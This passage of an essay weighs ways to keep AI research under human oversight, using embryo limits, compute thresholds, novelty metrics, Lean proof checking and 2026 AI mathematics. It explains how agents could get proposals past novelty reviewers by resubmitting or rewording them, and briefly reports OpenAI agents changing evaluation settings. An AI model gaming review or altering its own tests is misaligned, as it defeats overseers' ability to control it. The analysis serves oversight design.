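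The limit's long survival is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than five or six days, and for about thirty years the limit forbade something that nobody could do. Matthews and colleagues observe that researchers gave up almost nothing by accepting it, while opponents of all embryo research gave up their demand for a complete ban.

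Pressure on the limit began in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York reported growing embryos for up to 14 days, the point at which both teams stopped. Matthews and colleagues found in 2021 that scientists still appeared to respect the limit even where the law did not require it, as with privately funded researchers in the United States. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, by mid-2026 UK researchers could have grown embryos for longer but destroyed them at 14 days because the law required it. This decade of restraint is good evidence that an arbitrary limit can hold against people who have reasons to cross it. It helped that these researchers were few, worked in laboratories that inspectors could visit, and needed the public's goodwill.

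In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries look to, removed human embryo research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, describe the 14 months of discussion behind the change. Some of their group dissented, but most favored extending the limit. They thought a blanket ban could block important research, and noted that other scientists had kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, so human embryos could probably survive past 14. They also worried about timing, because the society revises its guidelines only every five years.

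The society called for public discussion instead of choosing a new number, and said that a specialized committee could consider longer experiments one at a time where the public and the law supported them. Robin Lovell-Badge, who worked on the guidelines, told Scientific American that he expected review to get tougher the longer a researcher wanted to keep an embryo. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published a critique pointing out that research past 14 days now appeared in none of the society's categories, and that the society had dropped the limit without public engagement and only then recommended it. In effect, the society replaced a fixed rule with case-by-case judgment before anyone had worked out how to make those judgments.

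Embryo models were also making the count of days less useful. Scientists can now grow these structures, which resemble early embryos, from stem cells. The models do not start with fertilization, so there is no first day to count from. Matthews and colleagues note that a model could take less than 14 days to imitate a stage that real embryos reach around day 17, without ever forming a primitive streak. The UK limit, which relies on the day count and the primitive streak, would not stop this.

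The society had earlier tried to classify such work by "organismal potential", roughly the capacity to develop into a living organism, but found the term hard to define. In 2021 it graded the models by how much of an embryo they represent. Scientists normally only have to report a model of one tissue or process, while a model of the whole embryo needs a full review. The society also banned putting any embryo model into a uterus. Unlike the grades, the ban doesn't require judgment, because it depends on what someone does with the model and not on how closely it resembles an embryo.

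The UK's fertility regulator, the HFEA, has recommended that Parliament extend the 14-day limit. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, researchers could apply case by case to go beyond 14 days, but never beyond 28. The Health Council of the Netherlands has also recommended 28 days for the Dutch limit, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. In a 2017 poll of 1,740 people in the UK, 48 percent supported extending the limit to 28 days and 19 percent wanted to keep it at 14. As of early December 2026, Parliament had not changed the limit, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* still treated its future as open.

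People who feared a slippery slope can say that pressure to move the limit on embryo research began as soon as scientists could reach it. Others reply that the limit made society stop and decide before going further. The history fits both descriptions, but the speed of the change matters more for the confinement plan. Scientists took more than thirty years to reach the embryo limit, and the public debate has gone on for another ten. An AI system might go from being unable to reach a limit on novelty to pressing against it within a few months.

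Research also has no measure like an embryo's age, which rises at the same rate in every laboratory and cannot reach day 20 without passing day 14. A research program can move from routine calculation to a new concept in an afternoon, as Planck nearly did.

### Limits on computing power and on capability

The closest thing AI regulators have to a simple numerical measure is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, and regulators can check it against records. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and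 the Commission can also designate models below the number. The Act therefore combines a rule that is easy to apply to every model with a standard for the few that need closer review.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10²⁶. This threshold is ten times the European one, which suggests that neither is the only right choice, but both are usable, just as different speed limits work in different countries.

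Regulators have had to keep refining what they count. Much of a model's ability now comes from further training after the first long run, so California includes that later training in the total. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties if, as a rough test, the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The guidelines also set the approximate threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ operations, ten times higher than in a draft a few months earlier. California's legislators expected the line to need moving, so they required a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

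These limits have the same weakness that embryo models exposed, which is that the quantity regulators count may not track what they fear. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Three years after regulators set a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a model trained with that many would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ when they set the limit. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a related reason for vetoing an earlier bill in 2024, saying that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A 2023 US executive order had tried to address this by setting a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

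None of these limits measures novelty. To use them to confine AI to normal science, someone would have to show that AI needs a minimum amount of computation to change frameworks, and that models with less can still do useful normal science. Ngo describes a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to general intelligence, which gives little reason to expect such a threshold.

AI companies have tried to track the danger more closely by setting capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A typical threshold is the ability to give serious help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. The company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. But capabilities can't be measured directly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant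 threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took the same approach to biological risk when it released ChatGPT agent two months later. Google DeepMind's framework includes tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a threshold.

These safety margins show that a company can act before it is certain. The companies have also loosened their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its reasons were that other developers were pressing ahead and that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

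So some limits are easier to change than others. The companies revised theirs within a few years on their own authority, and the stem cell society dropped its ban after consulting experts, but the UK's 14-day limit has not changed because changing it takes an act of Parliament. Choosing a stopping point beforehand, as Bratman advised the self-torturer to do, works better when the person who wants to go on cannot change it.

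### Measuring novelty in time

A limit on novelty needs a unit of measurement, as other limits have days or operations. The best-known candidate is the disruption index, or CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. A paper counts as a fresh starting point when later papers cite it without its sources, and as an addition to those sources when they cite both.

Let n_F be the number of later papers that cite only the new work, n_B the number that cite both the new work and at least one of its sources, and n_R the number that cite only the sources. Then

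CD = (n_F − n_B) / (n_F + n_B + n_R).

The score runs from −1, for work that only consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that completely replaces it. If, of ten later papers, seven cite only the new work, two cite both it and its sources, and one cites only the sources, the score is (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5, so the new work is fairly disruptive.

The index gives sensible results for some famous papers. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix scored 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which made it much easier to calculate the behavior of electrons in materials, scored −0.22, although it was the basis of a Nobel Prize. But as Bird pointed out, the double helix overturned no framework. The index measures whether later scientists stop citing older work, and they can do that without giving up its concepts.

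Park and his colleagues' measure also comes too late to enforce a limit. It counts citations over the five years after publication, but an overseer would need the answer before the work began. In those five years, an AI research program could have built thousands of further projects on the result.

Even with decades of data, researchers disagree about what the index shows. Park and his colleagues analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that average disruptiveness had fallen steeply since 1945. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that the decline came largely from gaps in the database. If a paper's reference list is missing, no later paper can be counted as citing its sources, so n_B and n_R are both zero and the paper scores 1. Missing lists are more common among older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive. Park and his colleagues answered in 2025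 that the decline remains when they leave those papers out.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues made the separate criticism that reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite a work's sources along with the work itself. In the example above, if one of the seven papers added a reference to one of those sources, the score would fall from 0.5 to (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3, although nobody's opinion of the new work had changed. A gate that depended on such a score would be easy to manipulate, especially for AI agents that write both the new work and the papers that cite it.

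Other measures are available as soon as a draft exists. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues scored 17.9 million papers by how unusual the pairs of journals in their reference lists were. They found that the most influential papers mostly combined familiar sources and added a few unusual ones. This is discouraging for an overseer, because such papers look conventional in most respects, and an AI that chooses its own references can make its papers look even more conventional.

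Language models can also judge a paper from its text. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of how people and AI agents do research together, discusses SchNovel, a test that gives a language model the titles and abstracts of two papers and asks which is more novel. The models' answers depended partly on the order in which they saw the papers, and adding the researchers' affiliations could bias them toward papers from a leading university. SchNovel also treats the more recent paper as the more novel one. That is a reasonable way to label thousands of pairs, but by that rule a measurement of the gravitational constant published this year would be more novel than Einstein's theory of gravity.

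Human judges may do better with proposals. In a 2025 study that Liang and colleagues describe, experts in language research rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, and they rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel and slightly less feasible. Experts can therefore score novelty before anyone does the research, but their scores may be wrong. The researchers proposed carrying out the ideas as full projects to find out what they led to.

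Liang and colleagues borrow from Kuhn to sort research into three kinds, each of which calls for different human oversight. In puzzle-solving, goals and methods are settled, and people should check that the AI followed the procedure and used its tools correctly. In anomaly evaluation, people judge unexpected findings and contested claims, and they should compare the evidence and make sure that minority opinions are not lost. In paradigm-shift exploration, people look for new concepts or directions, and they should ask where an idea came from, what it assumes and how someone could test it.

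This is a graded scheme much like the one for embryo models, and it is more useful to an overseer than a single line. But Liang and colleagues say the categories are "not strict boundaries" and that one project may move between them. Nor does the type of task determine the category. Searching the literature is puzzle-solving when an agent is collecting standard results, and anomaly evaluation when it is weighing conflicting ones. Liang and colleagues also say future work should test whether researchers can label real projects reliably. Until somebody does, nobody knows how wide a margin such a scheme would need.

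In *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics*, the physicist James Wells (2026) offers a finer way to describe the size of a contribution. He considers all the theories that fit the evidence at a given time, and judges a contribution's size by its scope, centrality, depth and future leverage, meaning how much further change it makes possible. His evidence comes from work that has already won major prizes. Reviewers could estimate scope from a proposal, but future leverage, which an overseer most wants to know, is the hardest to judge.

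Wray's first condition is a change in how scientists sort things into kinds. Overseers could also apply this condition by listing protected definitions and sending any proposal that affects one to a full review. People could see when a proposal affected a listed definition, as they can see when the primitive streak appears. But a reframed proposal could avoid the list, just as embryo models avoid the count of days.

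### What volume does to a margin

Suppose, generously, that reviewers can score a project's novelty from 0 to 100 before it starts. The danger begins at 60, and overseers set the limit at 50 to be safe. Reviewers' scores follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

A project whose true novelty is 60 passes only if reviewers score it below 50, which is two standard deviations too low. About 23 of every 1,000 such projects would get through. That rate may be good enough for a human institution that sees a handful of dangerous proposals in a decade, but it is much worse for AI agents that generate proposals continuously, because the number that get through rises in proportion to the number submitted. The last column of this table shows how low the limit would have to be to let only one dangerous project through on average.

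| Projects with a true novelty of 60 | Number that pass a limit of 50 | Limit needed to let only one through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 44.5 |
| 10,000 | 228 | 41.4 |
| 100,000 | 2,275 | 38.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,750 | 36.2 |

The limit has to drop by only about eight more points when there are a thousand times as many dangerous projects, but lowering it blocks much more harmless research. A project with a true novelty of 45 passes a limit of 50 about 84 percent of the time, and a limit of 36.2 only about 4 percent of the time. Overseers facing a million dangerous proposals would have to stop most of the normal science that the plan was supposed to allow.

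The bell curve also makes the margin look more effective than it is, because it makes very large errors almost impossible. Real reviewers sometimes misread a project completely, as someone who saw only Faraday's published papers might have misread his work. If that happens to one dangerous project in a hundred, about ten in every 1,000 dangerous projects will get through even if overseers lower the limit a great deal.

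Agents can also resubmit refused projects. If a project has a true novelty of 60 and the reviewers' errors are independent each time, its chance of being approved at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.977ⁿ, or about 21 percent for ten attempts and 50 percent for thirty. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent may just revise its proposal until a reviewer accepts it. If the agent learns which wording makes its projects look 5 points less novel, about 159 in 1,000 such projects are approved on the first attempt instead of 23.

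Overseers can respond by averaging the scores of four independent reviewers, which cuts the standard deviation from 5 to 2.5 and would let only about 3 in 100,000 projects at 60 pass. But reviewers who trained in the same field, or who are copies of the same AI model, tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in their scores comes from errors they share, averaging four of them still lets about 6 in 1,000 through.

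A more reliable measure is to limit how many projects anyone can submit and how often they can resubmit them. With a novelty limit of 50 and one reviewer, overseers who tolerate an average of one dangerous project getting through can review about 44 projects with a novelty of 60. If one proposal in a hundred is that novel, they can review about 4,400 proposals in total, which a large team of agents might produce in a day. A limit on volume is also easy to enforce because it only requires counting. Approved projects could still add up, however, so overseers would need to check their total distance from a fixed baseline as well as the novelty of each one.

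## Limiting an AI's authority to revise its own framework

Another reply to the continuum objection is to limit an AI's authority over its framework. The AI may propose any reframing, however radical, but only people can adopt it. Unlike a limit on novelty, this rule doesn't require anyone to measure a project's novelty before it starts, which nobody can yet do well.

Astronomers already separate proposing a change to some of their terms from adopting it. Anyone could argue that Pluto was not a planet, but the official definition changed only when members of the International Astronomical Union voted on it in August 2006. They did not have to decide first whether the change was normal science or a small revolution. Because large and small reframings go through the same vote, a continuum between them causes no difficulty. This also fits Toulmin's picture of science, in which individuals suggest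 many variants and the profession keeps a few. An AI could suggest variants too, while people continued to choose which to keep.

Several designs for AI systems separate proposing a change from adopting it in this way. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) follows one change through a teaching system in which an AI works from a shared map of concepts. Someone proposes a new route to the concept of energy. Software checks that the change doesn't make two ideas each require the other. Researchers compare it with what they know about how students learn, and a small group tries it out. One branch of the project then adopts it, an academic committee approves it for the shared map, and a log records the evidence. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) recommends a similar process for every change to a system's rules or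 its ontology, meaning its formal list of the kinds of thing it recognizes. The process is meant to make such changes "controlled events rather than uncontrolled drift", and the system keeps old versions so that people can restore them.

*From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (2026) describes a business system in which an AI suggests new concepts from its own experience. People review each concept before it enters the ontology, and the suggestions cannot change the layer that contains the governing rules.

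*AgentOnto* (2026), a system for analyzing company data, leaves out the human step. It tries a proposed ontology on two sets of questions with known answers. One set covers what the change should correct, and the other covers what should stay the same. If Oₜ is the current ontology and O′ the proposed one, then

Oₜ₊₁ = O′ if O′ passes both sets, and Oₜ otherwise.

Whoever writes the questions has authority over this ontology, so an AI that wrote them would have that authority even if every change had passed a test.

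### Four things an AI might revise

"Its own framework" can mean several things, and they differ in how well overseers can control them.

| What an AI might revise | A possible limit | What overseers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in its published results | Only people change shared definitions, databases and textbooks | Every change to a shared text |
| Concepts it works with | It keeps its notes in an approved vocabulary | The notes, but not most of what happens inside the network |
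| Standards for judging its work | It cannot edit its tests, scoring code or acceptance criteria | Whether these have changed |
| Its goals or training | No training run starts without human approval | Whether a run took place, but not what goals came out of it |

Published concepts are the easiest to control because anyone can compare the old and new text of a shared definition.

An AI's working concepts are the hardest part of its framework to restrict. An AI required to write in the vocabulary of phlogiston might still use a concept like oxygen to predict how things burn, and its notes would not show this. Restricting its vocabulary could even do harm, since people would find its reasoning harder to follow.

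Overseers can store tests and scoring code where the AI has no permission to write, and compare them regularly with a protected copy. This limit matters because an AI that controlled its own standards could change them to suit its theories, as the ether theorists did. The limit depends on computer security. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own computers (discussed below).

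People can also control when training happens, because training a large model takes a lot of computing power and leaves records. They have much less control over what the model learns. An AI can learn a goal that matches the intended one on every training example but differs from it afterwards, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

Under the confinement plan, the danger is thinking that remakes frameworks, which belongs mostly in the second row of the table, where overseers can check least. The reply protects against a different danger, an AI that acts on its own reframings without anyone's consent. Two designs try to strengthen that protection, one by removing the AI's goals and the other by keeping the standards fixed.

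### An AI that explains without pursuing goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Its world model generates theories that might explain the available data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is by averaging over the theories T in proportion to how well the data D support them:

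P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all T.

Suppose that, given the data, one theory is 70 percent likely to be true and predicts a 1 percent chance that an experiment will cause harm, while another is 30 percent likely and predicts a 40 percent chance. The system would report a chance of harm of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.127, or about 13 percent. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1 percent.

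Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and some ability to act on the world, and that each of these comes in degrees. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but act only by giving probabilities. It would train on a fixed set of data, so it could not do better in training by changing the world, and it would carry no memory from one question to the next. In research, it would suggest experiments likely to tell rival theories apart, and people would carry them out and add the results to the data.

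This design does not limit novelty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal, in which the system would treat published theories as claims somebody made rather than as facts. It could then assign a high probability to a rival of the accepted framework if direct observations supported the rival, and people would decide whether to adopt it. If this worked, premise 1 of the confinement plan would be false, because an AI could remake frameworks without planning toward any outcome.

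The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument for safety. Take all the predictors that random initialization could produce and sort them by how badly they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level, and let C be the most by which training can increase that share. Then, at every point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

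If one predictor in a billion were dangerous (R) and training multiplied that share by a thousand (C), the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together. They expect C to be small because training never rewards an answer for its effects.

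Both expectations are plausible, but the theorem does not establish them. The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, and cases where several such systems interact. It relies on a procedure for separating facts from claims, and Bengio and colleagues state the requirements for that procedure without specifying how to meet them.

The gap that matters most for the confinement plan concerns creativity. Yudkowsky argued that insight comes to people who are looking for something, and Bengio and colleagues allow that creative thought may require some agency. They would put that agency in ordinary program code around the predictor, where people could read it and the predictor could block harmful steps. This is better than agency hidden inside the network. But their safety argument excludes agents built on top of the predictor, so it does not cover the part of the system that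 might do the creative work. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component and would surround it with independent verification and operational controls.

The system does not yet exist in its full form. Bengio launched the organization LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes the work as under way.

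### Work inside a fixed checker

Lean, a computer language for writing mathematical proofs, lets an AI invent freely while the rules for checking its work stay fixed. A user states a theorem in Lean and writes commands for proving it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns these commands into a single program, which a component called the kernel checks against the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and it has only about 5,000 lines of code, so people can audit it.

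An AI working in Lean may freely add definitions. A definition only names something built from existing parts, so it does not change what anyone can prove about the old concepts. A new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, could change that, but overseers can list the axioms that a proof relies on. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem from quantum computing. People set the objectives and audited the main theorem and every definition it depends on. The finished proof used only the three standard axioms of ordinary mathematics.

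In the table's terms, this design lets the AI revise the concepts but not the standards. It also makes the AI's trustworthiness matter much less. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a proof about three-dimensional spaces that runs to 1,945,081 lines. Reading it line by line would be impractical, and nobody has to, because the kernel has checked every step.

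The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a theorem from the theory of gases that Lean accepted although it was trivially true. A human reviewer noticed that the theorem was about a class of functions whose only member, as formalized, was the zero function. The paper also describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they assumed a result without proving it.

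People therefore have to check the definitions and the final statement themselves. This takes much less work than checking the proof, and sometimes others have already done it. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library, have confirmed its statements of several famous problems, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal version matches the claim. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) stresses the match between the two because, in the case it examines, the same model found the proofs and translated them into Lean.

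Outside mathematics, a checker of this kind can verify only deductions. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies Lean to system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of machines and processes from measured data. Lean's kernel can confirm that a method works if its assumptions hold, but engineers have to find out whether a real machine satisfies them. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) uses Lean to check the logic of arguments about patents. The kernel does not check the machine-learning scores those arguments start from, which measure how well a product matches a patent claim.

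Planck's work on heat radiation shows where the limit falls. A checker could confirm his derivation with or without the last step he left out, but only the measurements in Berlin showed which version described a real oven.

Measurements can also serve as a fixed standard, but they can be expensive to obtain. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate answer takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Overseers in such fields could reserve a set of experiments that the AI cannot alter. But a fixed set of tests would reject the deepest changes, in which scientists disagree about what counts as a test, just as Reid's standard rejected the ethers. People would have to decide when to change the tests, with no checker to verify their decisions.

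### Novelty that changes the whole mind

Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essays on novelty give reasons to doubt that a rule about adoption would constrain the part of an AI that matters. *endo dia para and ecto systemic novelty* distinguishes new understanding that fits into the existing mind, such as learning a new word or how to open a car door, from new understanding that shifts the whole system. An example of the second kind is acquiring a general habit, such as looking for the boundaries of things, and applying it automatically to every subject. Novelty can also form a separate subsystem or remain outside the mind.

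When an AI acquires such a habit, almost everything it does may change, even though it has proposed nothing for people to reject. What overseers knew about it may also stop being true, even about parts that look the same, just as a program can behave differently after someone rewrites a function it uses.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that nobody can set the limits of scientific practice in advance. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games, can find moves that no human understands and still be safe, because it only plays a narrow kind of game. A scientist has to keep reorganizing their thinking to describe an ever wider range of things. This argument is a serious problem for the confinement plan, which depends on a boundary around permitted thinking. It is a smaller problem for a rule about authority, which can leave the subject matter open and still reserve the tests and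 training runs for people.

The most damaging objection to the reply is that agency comes with novelty, and without warning. To understand a great deal that is new, a mind has to investigate unfamiliar situations by itself, and Benson-Tilsen suspects that this cannot be separated from agency. Scientist AI depends on the opposite view, with people carrying out the experiments and the system only explaining the results. The dispute is over whether an AI can find deep new concepts by explaining data it did not collect itself. AlphaFold made useful discoveries that way, but it invented no concepts.

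Ideas that people can manage one at a time may also be unmanageable together. Benson-Tilsen's example is the knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapon from spare parts, where each idea might be harmless without the others. A committee that approved each idea on its merits would have approved all the knowledge needed for the weapon without considering the weapon itself. Reviewers would need to examine the whole collection periodically, as well as each addition.

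Benson-Tilsen presents these essays as notes, and they rely on argument and analogy rather than experiments. They also apply less directly to current AI than to a mind that changes continually. Most language models have fixed weights between training runs, so changing the whole network requires a training run, which people can refuse to start. This defense is incomplete because the notes and shared memories that AI agents keep can change an agent's behavior without training.

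Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, reach similar worries from a formal starting point. They study open-ended AI, which keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. Let L(t, s) be how badly an observer who has seen everything up to time t predicts what the system will produce at time s. The system is novel if, for any later time s, there is a still later time u with

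expected L(t, u) > expected L(t, s).

An observer who stops learning will always meet something even more surprising later. The system is learnable if an observer who keeps watching predicts later products better than one who stopped.

Novelty in this sense makes safety tests go out of date, because a test designed at time t covers only what its designers could imagine then. Sheth and colleagues add that parts which are safe separately can behave badly together. Learnability gives some hope, since people who keep up can predict more, but it also requires that the system not outpace them. Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety cannot all be high at once, so developers must cap at least one. They suggest that people could filter which products the system builds on in its next round, and that a budget could limit the complexity of its products to what people can understand.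 The filter is in effect a rule about adoption, and the budget would keep it meaningful by keeping the products understandable to the people who apply it.

### How much authority people would keep

Authority comes in degrees too. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) expects people to check AI results closely at first and to hand over some decisions as evaluation shows that the AI is reliable. This is already happening with Lean. Human contributors review what goes into Mathlib, but Lean's website describes a newer project built on Mathlib in which people set the direction through roadmaps and AI contributors write and review the code. A laboratory could go from approving every change to approving a sample, then only the roadmap, and finally to hearing about changes afterwards. No single step has to look like giving up control, so the continuum objection applies to authority as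 well as to novelty.

Letting an AI make revisions on its own only when they are small makes the problem worse. *Epi-Logic* (2026), a proposed control system for AI agents, separates adjusting the parameters of a schema, roughly the agent's current model of its task, from switching to another schema. A switch requires tests, a trial in a closed environment and a record for auditors. This is sensible when every schema is written out explicitly. In science, though, a rule that allows small reframings and sends large ones to a committee needs a line between small and large, which the reply was meant to avoid.

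A limit on authority still has an advantage over a limit on novelty, because people can measure how much they have delegated. They can calculate the share of adopted changes that a person approved, and Google DeepMind already publishes a similar figure for its code, discussed below. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far a field has moved from its framework.

Reviewers may also approve things they can't follow. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) shows 227 definitions and statements that a person would have to check for one theorem about Brownian motion. At ten minutes each, checking them would take a specialist about 38 hours, or a week's work. If agents finished one such theorem a day, the specialist would soon have to skim or let the queue grow.

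The reply depends on checking being easier than discovering. This is true of a Lean proof, but checking a new scientific concept means judging whether the field would be better off with it. Astronomers took generations to make that judgment about Copernicus's ideas. AI reviewers may not solve this problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* cites evidence that they agree with experts less on open research questions than on established breakthroughs.

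People can also adopt a concept without approving it. Suppose that a cancer laboratory uses an AI's way of grouping tumors to decide which samples to study. After two years, its data, software and staff's habits all follow the grouping, and a committee that meets to consider it has little real choice. Wray's point that only communities have revolutions weakens the reply here, since communities mostly change their concepts by using them, as chemists did with oxygen, without a committee vote. Sheth and colleagues go further, warning that people who see enough of an AI's output may come to accept it as normal, so that the AI reshapes the values that were supposed to guide it.

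These problems weaken the reply most where concepts spread informally, and much less for shared definitions, tests and training runs, which are adopted at a particular moment. A log can record that moment, and a person can refuse the change without anyone having to score how novel it is. The log also helps with cumulative drift, because reviewers can compare version 400 of a set of definitions with version 1 as well as version 399. If the approved changes turn out badly, the field can go back to version 1, provided somebody still knows how to work with it. To keep that option, the field would have to continue training some of its scientists in the old concepts.

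## What current AI systems show about the plan's two assumptions

The confinement plan assumes that an AI can become very good at solving puzzles without becoming able to reframe. It also assumes that the danger lies mainly in novel work, so an AI held to routine work is safe. When Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2021, no AI system was good enough at research to test either assumption. By the end of 2026 there was evidence on both, mostly from mathematics, computer security and AI research.

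### What AI brought to mathematics in 2026

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn several numbers into several others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian of such a map measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. Near any point where the Jacobian is not zero, the map has an inverse. Keller conjectured that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

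On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. It is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point.

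The counterexample is quick to check but was much harder to find. Three polynomials of degree seven have 360 coefficients in total, and about 1,300 coefficients of their Jacobian must be zero. The mathematician Terence Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a counterexample (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, What's new blog, 2026).

Tao then set out an explanation that uses only familiar ideas. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any one of its factors can be the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic. The cubic alone therefore doesn't determine the pair. Someone who already knows roughly which pair it was can recover it, provided the two polynomials share no root, because a small change in the cubic moves its roots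 only slightly and it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. Multiplication therefore has an inverse near each such pair but none overall, as a counterexample requires. The remaining step is to cut the set of pairs down to a copy of ordinary three-dimensional space. One of three possible kinds of cut does this, and Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

The question was 87 years old, and the answer uses concepts algebraists already had. In Kuhn's terms, it is a solved puzzle, although a very hard one. The two-dimensional case is still open.

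The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. One form of the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n never differs from its predicted value by much more than √n. Another is that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known only that every zero is less than 1/2 away from the line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that an earlier AI proof had reduced this bound to 3/8. In November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude reduced it to zero.

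Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Alpöge's account of how the proof was found. It builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge was trying to combine two different ideas that worked together in a toy setting, one of them already new, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Stepanov's argument relied on functions that vanish many times at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would be about √X lifts long.

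In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought on a first look that the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large existing bodies of theory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Other mathematicians emphasized what was new. In Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Hector Pasten said the proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that had been only partly connected, and Carlo Pagano expected its ideas to open new lines of research in number theory.

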